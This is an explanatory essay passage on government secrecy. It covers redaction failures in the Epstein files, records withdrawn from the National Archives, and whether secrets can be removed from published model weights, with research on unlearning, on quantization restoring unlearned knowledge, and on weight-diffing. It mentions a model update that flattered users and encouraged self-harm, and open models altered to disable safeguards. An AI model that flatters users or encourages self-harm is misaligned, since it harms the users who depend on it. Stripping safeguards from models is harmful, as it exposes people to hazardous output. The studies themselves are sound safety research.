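The success rates come from questions built to be answerable, so they are weak evidence of how often real secrets are at risk. The finding about cuts matters more and applies to AI models trained on secrets. Removing one fact from a model may achieve little if the model still holds the facts that imply it, and a model can combine those facts itself, unlike a set of declassified documents.

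### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

The government's case against *The Progressive* is the best-known attempt to suppress a conclusion drawn from scattered facts. In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, set out to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He read unclassified publications, toured weapons plants, interviewed people who knew the field and wrote an article for the magazine. When a draft reached the Energy Department, officials said it contained Restricted Data, and in March 1979 the government sued to stop publication.

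The magazine argued that everything in the article came from public sources. The government replied that public facts can become secret when combined, if the result would do the country immediate and irreparable harm. Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction on 26 March. He found that the article contained ideas not available to the public. He doubted that it would serve as a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

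The injunction against *The Progressive*'s article lasted six months. In that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had mistakenly declassified them. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that set out much the same ideas as the article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether combining public facts can create a secret.

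Morland came close enough to alarm the Energy Department, so piecing facts together can work even on one of the most closely guarded subjects. But he also relied on conversations with insiders, and he later had to correct part of the article. By suing him, the government signaled to foreign readers that the article was worth studying. An official who withholds a document without comment reveals much less.

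### How much secrecy the mosaic justifies

Historians and campaigners for open government object to how far officials can take the argument. Any fact might be the missing piece of a mosaic, so an official who wants to withhold a record can nearly always give a reason. Outsiders can't show the reason is bad without seeing the secret it protects. Markoff reported that when Naccache and Whelan presented their work in 2004, experts on the Freedom of Information Act feared that agencies would use the work as an excuse to release even less. Aftergood told him that secrecy researchers cared about the technique because there are "all kinds of things withheld by government agencies improperly".

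Comparing redacted and unredacted versions of a document can test that complaint. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission published the transcript of the hearing that cost the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer his security clearance, with some passages removed. The Energy Department released those passages in 2014. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, went through them on his blog. Many concerned the dispute over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and some of the testimony favoured Oppenheimer. Richard Polenberg, a historian who had edited the transcript, told *The New York Times* that it was hard to see why officials had classified them.

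A smaller experiment by Rollings and Oard also suggests that withholding often makes no difference. They hid 150 randomly chosen links in a network of facts and asked three programs to infer them. The programs could infer 21 from the public part alone, so withholding anything else could not protect those. None of the programs could infer another 46 even with the material under review, so those were safe anyway. No single deletion helped in 35 more cases, and one deletion made the secret harder to infer in only 48. Real secrets are not random, so the proportions will differ, but a reviewer who invokes the mosaic theory should be able to say which group a record belongs to.

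The fear that readers will work out what was removed is most justified when they start with a short list of possibilities and need only a little more information to choose among them, as with the name of a living source or the nationality of a partner intelligence service. It is much less justified for a sixty-year-old policy dispute. Rollings and Oard note that searching for mosaic risks takes so much time that a great deal of harmless material stays closed because it hasn't been reviewed.

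Klein takes the threat from language models seriously but still calls it "deeply misguided" to respond by cutting transparency sharply. He considers an old proposal by William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, to publish what voters need for political decisions and withhold the technical detail. Klein doubts this would work, because officials would be tempted to count every doubtful case as technical. In September 2026, Dent reported in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that the government intends to use AI on Freedom of Information Act requests, and that this could lead agencies to withhold even more.

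## Mass releases and attempts to take them back

The US Justice Department had little time to check everything readers might infer from its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which President Trump signed on 19 November 2025, gave the department 30 days to publish the unclassified records. It published about 3.5 million pages, exposed many of the people it was supposed to protect, and then withdrew several thousand files.

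### The law and the review

Judge Emmet Sullivan's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the law's terms. The law required officials to post the records online in searchable, downloadable form by 19 December 2025. They could withhold victims' personal information, child sexual abuse material, anything that would jeopardize an active investigation, images of death or injury, and properly classified information, but they could not withhold anything to spare someone embarrassment. They had to publish a written justification for every redaction and an unclassified summary, much like a tearline, of each classified passage they withheld. In February 2026 the department told Congress that it had withheld nothing as classified.

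The reviewers mostly had to hide victims' identities. That should have been easier than spotting a nuclear secret in a diplomatic cable, because the department already knew many of the names and could search for them with software. Judge Richard Berman, who had presided over Epstein's criminal case, warned the department before the release that victims' safety and privacy "are paramount", according to OPB's *Justice Department can unseal records from Epstein’s 2019 sex trafficking case* (2025).

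The department published the files in batches on 19, 20, 22 and 23 December and on 30 January, six weeks after the deadline. The January batch was by far the largest, with some 3 million pages. The department also released about 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. It redacted or withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges such as attorney-client privilege, although Congress had not listed these privileges as grounds for doing so.

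At the end of December Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, announced an "all hands on deck approach" and said the department was asking as many lawyers as possible to help, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Working ‘Around the Clock’ to Review Remaining Epstein Files* (2025). First-level reviewers decided whether each document fell under the law. Katie Phang, a journalist and lawyer who is suing the department, has said that generative AI software did the first review, according to Raw Story's *Blanche's 'telling' slip-up in filing leaves door open for Epstein files release* (2026). Phang is the department's opponent in court, and her account leaves unclear whether the software sorted files by relevance or marked names for redaction.

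Reading every published page once, at a minute a page, would have taken about 100 people working eight hours a day from the signing of the law to the last batch. A department with thousands of lawyers could manage that, but it would have had no time for a second reading, and it also held millions of pages it did not publish. Officials later said errors were inevitable given the volume, the speed and the number of lawyers involved, as Durkin Richer (2026) reported in *Justice Department publishes missing Epstein files involving uncorroborated claim about Trump*.

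### Names that got through

The first errors to attract attention were the familiar black boxes with text still underneath. In December, reporters copied hidden text out of a court exhibit, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*. The newspaper thought officials had drawn the boxes in Adobe Acrobat instead of using its redaction tool. However, the exhibit came from a lawsuit that the US Virgin Islands had brought against Epstein's executors, so the boxes may have been in the file before the Justice Department received it. If so, the department's mistake was to publish the file without testing it.

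Associated Press (AP) reporters found more such boxes in the January batch, where double-clicking revealed the text, according to a report carried by PBS (2026) and The Standard. They also found names crossed out too thinly to hide them, and names blacked out in one document but legible in another version of the same file.

This last kind of error becomes more likely as a release grows. Investigators often collect the same email several times, from the sender, the recipients and everyone who forwarded it. Suppose a victim's name appears in 20 copies, each copy goes to a different reviewer, and every reviewer catches the name 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 reviewers redact it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. One missed copy is enough to reveal the name, so the release would expose this victim almost two times in three. Grouping the copies and redacting them together would prevent this if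 the grouping is right.

Other names leaked in pieces. Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026), an NPR report, describes first and last names that appeared in separate documents, which made people easy to identify. A reviewer who sees only a first name may reasonably think it harmless. The department also told judges on 5 February that it was expanding its searches with new identifiers from victims and their lawyers, such as nicknames, email addresses and family names. A search for the Port Ellery clerk's full name would likewise miss a letter that used the clerk's nickname.

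Reviewers had to check photographs by eye. In one set of more than 100 pictures of one young woman, nearly everything was blacked out except in the last, which showed her face. *The New York Times* found dozens of uncensored photographs of naked young people, although the department had said it redacted all nude images.

The reviewers also hid too much. In December they blacked out some documents completely. Durkin Richer reported that in March the department published records of FBI interviews that it had left out because someone had coded them as duplicates. The woman in those interviews had made an uncorroborated accusation against President Trump, who denies wrongdoing, so critics suspected a cover-up. Whether or not the omission was deliberate, the department treated some different records as copies, and it also failed to treat some real copies alike.

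### What 0.001 percent counts

On 1 February Blanche told ABC that redaction errors were sporadic and came to ".001 percent of all the materials", which would be 35 of the 3.5 million pages. The next day the department told the judges that it had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files. Even 3,000 single-page items would make up nearly 0.09% of the pages, more than 80 times Blanche's figure.

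The two numbers may count different things. Blanche gave the percentage just after describing how the department responded when victims or their lawyers reported an exposed name, so he may have meant the reports received by then. The department withdrew files that "may have" identified victims, and some of those were probably harmless. But the victims' lawyers wrote of thousands of failures affecting nearly 100 people, and one woman had found 51 entries containing her private banking information. If those entries were on separate pages, they alone exceed Blanche's 35.

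Dozens of AP reporters were going through the files for news, and they described the kinds of mistake they came across on "multiple occasions". AP did not calculate an error rate, so its findings cannot establish how common the errors were. A count based on victims' complaints would be too low, because the files also exposed information about people who were not victims, such as a jail worker's full Social Security number.

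Dividing the number of redaction failures by all the pages also makes any release look safer than it is, since most pages contain nothing that needs hiding. In Lee's survey of court filings, the failure rate was far higher among documents with black boxes than among all documents. The comparable figure for the Epstein files would be the share of pages naming a victim where the name was left visible, but the department has not published it.

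### Taking the pages down

Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, wrote to Berman and another New York judge, Paul Engelmayer, on 2 February. (Sullivan's opinion attributes the letter to Blanche.) The Washington Times (2026) quotes Clayton attributing the disclosures to "various factors, including technical or human error". The department had taken down nearly everything that victims or their lawyers had identified, and a substantial number of documents its own staff had found. From then on, it would remove a document promptly when a victim flagged it and aim to repost a redacted version within 24 to 36 hours.

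This procedure relied on the victims to find the errors. They were good at it because they recognized their own names and nicknames, but each had to search millions of pages for herself while strangers could read them too. The lawyers asked Berman for "immediate judicial intervention". According to Sullivan's opinion, they said the disclosures had begun with the 20 December batch and the harm was "irreversible".

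Removing the files did not undo their effects elsewhere, either. At an unrelated sex trafficking trial in New York, lawyers for three brothers asked for a mistrial because the files included their clients' names, falsely suggesting a link to Epstein. The prosecutor replied that the documents had been withdrawn. The judge still had to question the jurors individually, and she refused the request only after each said they had seen no news about the brothers.

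Reposting a corrected file protects people only from readers who did not keep the original. Readers who did can also compare the two versions to find the sensitive names, because each new black bar marks one. The department had little choice but to repost, since Congress required it to publish the rest of the document.

### Judge Sullivan's orders

In January the law's sponsors in Congress asked Engelmayer to appoint a neutral expert to oversee the release. Prosecutors told him he had no authority to do so (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026). On 23 April the department's inspector general announced an audit, and four days later Phang sued, asking the court to order unlawful redactions removed and any missing material published.

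Sullivan granted a preliminary injunction on 25 June. He ordered the department to justify hiding certain names, start reviewing its foreign-language files and publish the required log of redactions. The department had argued that Phang had no right to sue, but had not answered her specific claims about the files, so he treated those claims as conceded. He could therefore conclude that the department was breaking the law without examining the redactions.

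A department spokesperson replied that Sullivan wanted it to expose victims who later became co-conspirators, according to Axios' *Judge orders DOJ to release more Epstein files* (2026). If some people were both victims and accomplices, it is unclear how a reviewer should apply to them a rule that protects victims and exposes accomplices. In July the department gave Sullivan ten unredacted documents to read in private. It defended nearly all its redactions but admitted hiding one of Epstein's own email addresses by mistake, according to Ms. Magazine's *Todd Blanche Confirmed as Attorney General* (2026).

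The department had left out the foreign-language files, saying that a first-level reviewer could not practicably tell whether they were relevant. Sullivan rejected that explanation on 16 September but called Phang's request to hold Blanche in contempt premature. The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) reports that on 28 October a federal appeals court refused to pause the review, because starting it would do the department no irreparable harm. The order does not require the department to publish any of those files.

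An order to publish is different, because an appeals court can reverse it but cannot make readers forget what they have seen. Such an order came in a dispute over handwritten notes from three of the FBI interviews that the department had miscoded, described in Jana (2026), *Justice Department Appeals Order to Release Epstein FBI Interview Notes*, a newsletter article that reproduces the court filings. The department argued that the notes duplicated typed reports it had already released. In October Sullivan pointed to nearly 100 examples of such handwritten notes already on its website. The department finished redacting the three sets within a week of his order, and on 9 November he told it to publish them by 23 November.

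The department appealed on 17 November. Sullivan had allowed for a temporary pause if, before the deadline, the department also asked the appeals court for a stay and a fast hearing. Phang said it requested the stay at nine o'clock on the last evening. She expected the appeal over the foreign-language files to reach oral argument in March 2027, about 15 months after the date by which Congress had wanted everything published.

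### Records recalled from the National Archives

Between 1999 and 2006, US agencies tried to take back paper records that had been open to researchers for years, because they believed other agencies had declassified them by mistake in the 1990s. Complaints from the researcher Matthew Aid and others led the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) to investigate. ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records. The count excluded pages containing Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, which the Energy Department was reporting to Congress separately.

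ISOO's staff examined 1,353 of the records and judged whether each still deserved classification. They found that 64% clearly did, 12% were questionable and 24% clearly should have stayed open. The results varied widely between the efforts they sampled:

| Effort | Records withdrawn | Sampled | Clearly justified | Questionable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, from 2002 | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
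| CIA, State Department intelligence files, 2000–2001 | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library, 2002–2005 | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, records found through the internet, 2005 | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Eisenhower Library, 2002 | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 24% figure describes the sample better than the withdrawals as a whole, because ISOO sampled all 134 of FEMA's records but only one in 44 of the Air Force's, which made up most of the total. Weighting each effort by its size lowers the share of records wrongly withdrawn to about 12%, or roughly 2,600 of the 22,053 in the table, and raises the questionable share to about 17%. FEMA's withdrawals were also wrong on procedural grounds, because the agency had properly declassified the records in 1994 and the rules in 2002 barred it from reversing that decision, whatever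 the records contained.

J. William Leonard, director of the Information Security Oversight Office, wrote in the *ISOO Director's Message* that even trained classifiers with the latest guides had "got it clearly right only 64% of the time". Weighting raised the figure to about 71%. Both figures are poor for people who had gone back to correct other reviewers' mistakes.

Many of the wrong decisions were deliberate. The CIA withdrew a considerable number of plainly unclassified records to hide which other records it was worried about. A gap on the shelf shows a researcher where to look, just as a new black bar does in a corrected file, and extra gaps are one way to hide the one that matters. But officials answering freedom-of-information requests, and even ISOO's own auditors, could not tell the records withdrawn as cover from the sensitive ones.

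Some of the withdrawals achieved almost nothing because copies were already in circulation. In 2005 the CIA noticed that a researcher had posted a collection of declassified documents online. The agency reviewed about 50,000 pages of the files they came from and had the Archives withdraw 254 records, including 28 that the CIA itself had released under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information Security Oversight Office also found withdrawn information in the State Department's published history of US foreign policy and in a CIA database that the public could search at the Archives.

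ISOO concluded that agencies had usually asked whether they could keep a record classified, and seldom whether withdrawing it would help. It wanted them to consider first how far the information had spread, and whether withdrawing an old record would draw attention it would otherwise never receive. The agencies agreed to announce future withdrawals and the number of records affected. Since 2003, the presidential order on classification had also allowed agencies to reclassify properly released information only if an agency head or deputy approved it in writing and the government could reasonably recover the information. Before the audit, no agency had reported a reclassification under that rule.

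### Paper, web pages and weights

Paper records are the easiest to recover. The archive holds the box, knows how long it has been open to the public, and may be able to find out who asked for it. If no one did, withdrawing the record makes it secret again. If one researcher photocopied it, the government can at least ask that person for the copies. But researchers lose access to everything else in the box until it is reshelved. In 2006, more than 932 boxes that agencies had finished with were still waiting for archivists to reshelve them.

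Congress had required the Epstein files to be downloadable, so the Justice Department could delete its own copies but not those on other people's computers. The removals were still worthwhile, because harassment grows with the number of people who can find a name, and most of them look on the department's website. With a weapon secret, one foreign intelligence service with a saved copy may be enough to cause the harm, and deleting the page afterwards protects the secret only from services that had not yet seen it.

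Published weights spread like the files on a website, and they are harder to correct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Removing a model from such a site makes it harder to find, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have.

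At that rate people download the model about 100,000 times a day. Many downloads are probably automatic repeats, and a sanitized government model might attract far fewer. Still, replacing a faulty file within a day or so, the Justice Department's target, would be too late. Users also retrain open models and publish the results, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have altered to disable safeguards. If a host deleted every exact copy of a faulty model, the retrained versions would remain, and some could still contain the secret.

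The mistake would also take longer to find. Victims could recognize their own names on a page, but a secret in a model's weights appears only when someone asks the right question, and few people cleared to recognize the answer would be asking. Officials who noticed would face the problem ISOO described, because withdrawing a model people had used for months would suggest it contained something valuable. Publishing a corrected model would also let outsiders compare it with the original.

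The 2003 rule doesn't cover RD, which the Atomic Energy Act governs, but its test is worth applying before publishing any model trained on secrets. The test is whether officials who found a secret in the model the next day could reasonably recover it. If the weights were downloadable, they could not. Casper and colleagues list staged release, in which a developer gives users partial access before publishing the weights, among the methods that need more research. During that stage the developer can still withdraw the model, as OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. But users who can only send the model questions will not discover what it would reveal if someone retrained its weights.

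## Removing knowledge from weights that already hold it

A government that wants to publish a model trained on secret files has to remove the secrets first, because it can't recall the weights afterwards. NSA's procedure for a document is to delete the secret passages, copy what is left into an empty file and read the result, but none of these steps works on a file of weights.

A model's weights contain no passage that a reviewer can read or delete, so the reviewer can only question the model and judge its answers. No one can list everything the model can work out, either. A reviewer can list the facts in the three sentences of the Port Ellery report, but a model trained on that report and on the port's staff rota might also name the clerk, which neither file does.

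The comparison with redaction still holds for the most common failure, in which a model stops giving an answer that its weights still allow it to produce, just as a redacted file can still contain the words under a black box.

A redacted file either still contains a word or doesn't, but a model can know something by degrees, for instance by answering correctly one time in ten. A model's unreliability favours the releaser. Text copied from under a black bar is exactly what the author wrote, but a model may invent its answer, so a foreign weapons programme would have to check it before relying on it.

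### Training a model to forget

Unlearning starts from two collections of text, a forget set of what the model should lose and a retain set on which it should perform as well as before. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes the common approach as further training meant to make the forget set less likely while keeping the model's behaviour on the retain set close to the original.

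Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, reverses ordinary training for the forget set and moves each weight in the direction that increases the model's error. Combined with ordinary training on the retain set, it changes each weight like this:

*w* becomes *w* + *η* × ∂*F*/∂*w* − *η* × *λ* × ∂*R*/∂*w*

Here *F* is the error on the forget set, *R* is the error on the retain set, *η* sets the step size, and *λ* sets the weight of the retain set. The first change makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, and the second repairs some of the damage this does to its performance on other data.

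Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the error on the forget set can keep growing. Without the second term, it soon ruins the model. Negative preference optimization is a gentler method that makes smaller corrections once the model is much less likely to produce the forgotten text than the original model was.

The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining from scratch gives exactly that but costs too much for a large model, so researchers retrain small test models and use them as a benchmark.

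### Suppression and removal

These methods specify which text should become less likely, but not what the model should do instead. The probability of a targeted sentence can fall because the model has lost the fact, because it now assigns more probability to a different sentence, or because its predictions have become worse in general. Counting correct answers doesn't distinguish the first two cases.

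Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, describe two models that do equally badly on questions about the forgotten material. In one, unlearning has dismantled the part of the calculation that produced the answers. In the other, that part still works, but a later step turns its result into a refusal. To tell the two apart, the researchers measured how much each connection in the network contributed to the answers before and after unlearning. The resulting score is 0 if the contributions haven't changed and about 1 if they have collapsed.

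They ran it on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, using WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A method called LUNAR, which redirects the model's internal signals, cut accuracy on the biology questions from 76% to 62%, but the measure stayed at 0.04, meaning the knowledge was almost untouched. A high value doesn't prove clean removal either. Another method, SimNPO, reached 1.43 by damaging the whole model, whose accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60% to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

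### What rounding brings back

Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer digits by rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value. The model then needs less memory and runs faster, so people who run open models on their own machines do it routinely.

Suppose that the largest weight in a block is 0.80. A common 4-bit method divides that by 8 to get the distance between allowed values, which is 0.10. An 8-bit version divides it by 128, which gives 0.00625. Now suppose that unlearning has lowered one weight in the block from 0.230 to 0.214:

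| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.230 | 0.214 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 0.23125 | 0.2125 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Rounding the edited weight to 4 bits erases the edit. An edit survives rounding only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two allowed values, as a change from 0.254 to 0.246 would if the midpoint were 0.25. If almost no edits do this, the rounded model is nearly identical to a rounded copy of the original model, which still contained the secret.

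In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens in practice. They applied six combinations of unlearning methods to models that had learned a collection of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the four combinations designed to preserve the models' other knowledge, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised that to 83%.

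The table gives the scores for one of these methods on the novels. The method combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's words match the correct ones. Each cell gives the score at full precision, then the score after 4-bit rounding.

| Model | Reciting the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the retain set |
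|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |

At full precision, the unlearned model recited the novels no better than a model retrained without them. After its weights were rounded to lower precision, it recited them almost as well as the rounded original. Its score on the retain set also rose, so rounding had reversed both the forgetting and the damage from unlearning. The retrained model still answered some questions about the novels, partly because its training material included a fan encyclopedia. Even perfect unlearning therefore leaves a model with whatever it can learn from the remaining text.

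Gradient ascent without protection for the retain set survived rounding, but only because the model had lost so much that it scored zero on both the forget set and the retain set. Two more elaborate 4-bit methods, which use sample text to choose the rounding, recovered about as much of the forgotten knowledge as simple 4-bit rounding did.

The edits are small because researchers want to preserve the model's other abilities. Unlearning benchmarks typically use a step size of 0.00001 or less, while Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with steps of up to 0.0003. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) reports an average change of 0.00003 per weight in a similar experiment on news articles, with 83% of the weights unchanged. After 4-bit rounding, more than 99.9% had the same value as in the original model.

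Their rounding used an unusually coarse step of 0.268 because they set it from the full range of the weights. Practical formats work on smaller groups of weights and have finer steps. In one common 4-bit format, Sadhu and colleagues put the narrowest step at about 0.00084, which was still 47 to 828 times larger than the edits from the usual methods.

The arithmetic of rounding may not fully explain why the knowledge returns. Mishra and Mehreen found that 99% of the weights also returned to their old values at 8 bits, yet Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding restored almost none of the knowledge. The coarse rounding steps may explain part of the mismatch. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a further reason in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. In their tests, the forgetting held only within a narrow range around the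 unlearned weights, while performance on the retain set tolerated much larger changes. Any large enough disturbance, including rounding, can then push the model out of the range where it forgets.

Removed knowledge that returns when a model's weights are rounded is the closest parallel to a black box drawn over text that is still in the file. The person who rounds the weights doesn't need a copy of the original, and doesn't need to know what the secret is or be looking for it. Google's software likewise produced a readable copy of the British submarine paper without anyone asking. The releaser can also catch the failure easily by rounding the model and repeating the tests before publishing.

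### Attempts to make forgetting survive

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called SURE, which makes larger edits, but only in the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten material. With the method in the table above, it cut recitation after rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on the retain set fell to 35.5, against 62.0 for the retrained model. With another method, it reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers warn that the results depend heavily on the settings.

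Several groups have tried to do better in 2026. Mishra and Mehreen required the unlearned model's outputs on the forget set to differ from the original's by a minimum margin. They report that this preserves forgetting after 4-bit rounding, but their figures for the news articles don't support it. After rounding, the unlearned model's recitation score was 24.4 without the margin and ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 across ten settings with it. The original model scored 36.2.

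Khan and Sohel (2026) argue in *DurableUn* that forgetting, preserving other knowledge and surviving rounding are in a three-way conflict. They tried to make the model forget 400 question-answer pairs about 40 invented authors and retain 3,600 others. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Method | Forget set, full precision | Forget set, 4-bit | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
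| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| DurableUn | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

GradDiff forgot the most at full precision, but rounding multiplied its score by 19. Khan and Sohel's method, DurableUn, trains the model to forget in both full-precision and rounded form. It was stable, but the model could answer hardly any questions about the authors it was supposed to remember. When they varied how strongly the training pushed for forgetting after rounding, retained accuracy dropped to 4.5% at every setting above a certain strength.

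The conflict is real, but they overstate it when they say that no configuration met all three of their targets: at most 5% on the forget set before rounding, at most 5% after rounding, and at least 50% on the retain set. SalUn missed by a tenth of a point in the run shown in the table. With its published settings, one run in three got under the 5% limit after rounding, and the average on the retain set was 58%.

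The experiment has other weaknesses. Khan and Sohel trained a small set of additional weights on top of a frozen model and simulated rounding only those weights. When they merged the two and rounded the result with standard software, 4-bit rounding restored none of the unlearned knowledge, but 8-bit rounding restored some of it for two methods. They call 8-bit rounding harmless in the main experiment because every score on the forget set was exactly zero. But four of the methods had barely unlearned anything and still answered 57% to 64% of the questions at full precision, so the simulated rounding probably broke those models' answers.

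Some methods keep their effect after rounding. MANSU, from Sadhu and colleagues, edits the roughly 3% of weights that contribute most to the forgotten answers, and enlarges any edit too small to survive rounding. On the Llama model it reduced accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 76.3% to 43.0%, and rounding lowered it further to 39.0%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by only three points. But the model still kept 27% of its original lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen 3, another open model of the same size, went from 80.3% to 58.1% after rounding and kept 60% of its lead.

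Wang and colleagues came closest to the ideal on the news articles. They trained the model to tolerate rounding errors in its most sensitive weights, and updated only the layers most involved in forgetting. After 4-bit rounding, their best balanced result scored 22.2 for recitation and 33.0 on questions about the forgotten articles, compared with 18.5 and 36.0 for the retrained model. On the retain set it scored 38.9, about a sixth below the retrained model's 46.5. Forgetting weakened somewhat in other 4-bit formats, where the score on forgotten questions rose to about 37 or 38, and a releaser can't test formats that don't exist yet.

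Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, also edited only selected layers. On a scale from 0 to 10, recitation fell from 5.80 to 1.24 after unlearning, then rose to 2.44 after 4-bit rounding. A version of SURE scored 2.42 after rounding. Prompts designed to bypass the unlearning still recovered forgotten content 11.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any method they tested. They say that their method does not guarantee erasure.

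### Comparing two versions of a model

A reader who compares two releases of the same document can learn more than either reviewer intended, and comparing two versions of a model can be similarly revealing. A government laboratory would probably start from a public model and train it further on its own files. If it published the result, anyone could compare the weights with those of the public version, and the differences would come only from the laboratory's work.

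*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such a comparison reveals. It examined 33 models that researchers had trained further on a narrow subject, starting from seven public models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty were trained on a set of false facts, for example about baking cakes, six on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six on a word-guessing game, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

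The researchers gave each model and its public original the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the differences between their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading. They converted the average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while it wrote. For the cake model, the words included "Culinary". For the model trained on lists of numbers, the most likely word was "cat", although that training included no text about cats.

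As a test of how informative the comparison was, GPT-5 guessed what each model had learned, and another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5 against the true answer. With the comparison and five questions to each pair of models, GPT-5 identified the broad subject or aim for 30 of the 33 models, or 91%, and earned a grade of 4 or 5, which required specific details, for 30%. Without the comparison but with 50 questions, those rates were 39% and 1%. With the comparison and no questions, they were 82% and 24%.

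The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by treating all text as if it were about cakes. When the researchers removed the average difference from the activations, the models predicted their narrow training texts less well, and two of the three models predicted ordinary text better.

This explanation also suggests a defence. When the training mix contained equal amounts of ordinary web text and narrow text, GPT-5 could not reliably name the subject, but the models learned the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model. Broad training, such as turning a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Adapting a model to a whole professional field left a trace somewhere in between.

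A weapons laboratory's model would probably resemble the last group. It would be no secret that the model had learned about nuclear weapons, but its emphasis within the subject might be secret. In the Port Ellery case, a comparison that turned up the words "rifles" and "Maravia" would reveal to the smugglers what the intelligence service was watching. The method recovers subjects and some details but not the files themselves. Minder and colleagues tested models that had not undergone unlearning, so it isn't known how much of such a trace unlearning would remove, or whether it would leave a new one.

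Removing too much knowledge may reveal what was removed. The unlearned Harry Potter model scored 15.1 on questions about the novels, roughly half the score of a model that had never trained on them. If a physics model gave less information about one topic than any ordinary textbook does, the omission would draw attention to that topic, much as the gaps on the National Archives' shelves showed researchers where to look.

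### The case for unlearning

Unlearning is good at stopping a model from reciting text. Di Gennaro and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance that a model recites a forgotten passage, based on how often it still favours the original next token (a word or word fragment). Suppose the passage has 100 tokens, and in 80 places the model gives the right one a probability of at most one half, even after seeing the correct text up to that point. Then the chance that it reproduces the whole passage is at most 0.5⁸⁰, less than one in a trillion trillion. The limit doesn't cover paraphrases, which they measured separately.

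They also found that unlearning need not get harder as models grow. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 memorized more of their training text at first, but after unlearning, scores on the forget set were about the same at every size, and performance on the retain set improved.

Recovery through rounding also varies widely. Sadhu and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding usually raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by less than six percentage points, but in one case by 13. Many users would gain little from the usual increase. A releaser who tests several formats can reject a model that fails in any of them.

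Unlearning suits the purposes for which most researchers developed it. A publisher who wants a novel removed from a model, or a person who wants an address removed, benefits if the model reproduces the text a hundred times less often. With a weapon secret, a leak to one capable reader may be enough to cause harm. That reader can query the model many times, round its weights in several ways, and train it further, which is already known to bring back unlearned knowledge.

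### What the tests leave out

The forget sets in these studies are very small. Khan and Sohel used 400 questions and answers in one experiment and 889 news passages in another. Mishra and Mehreen used about 1,700 tweets in one experiment. For comparison, the Energy Department's reviewers went through 52 million pages of other agencies' files for a single report to Congress in 1999.

Larger and more realistic sets seem to be harder to remove. In Khan and Sohel's tests, gradient ascent cut accuracy to 2.8% on the invented authors but only to 48% on the news passages. They used the same number of training steps for both, so longer training might have removed more, perhaps with more damage to the rest of the model.

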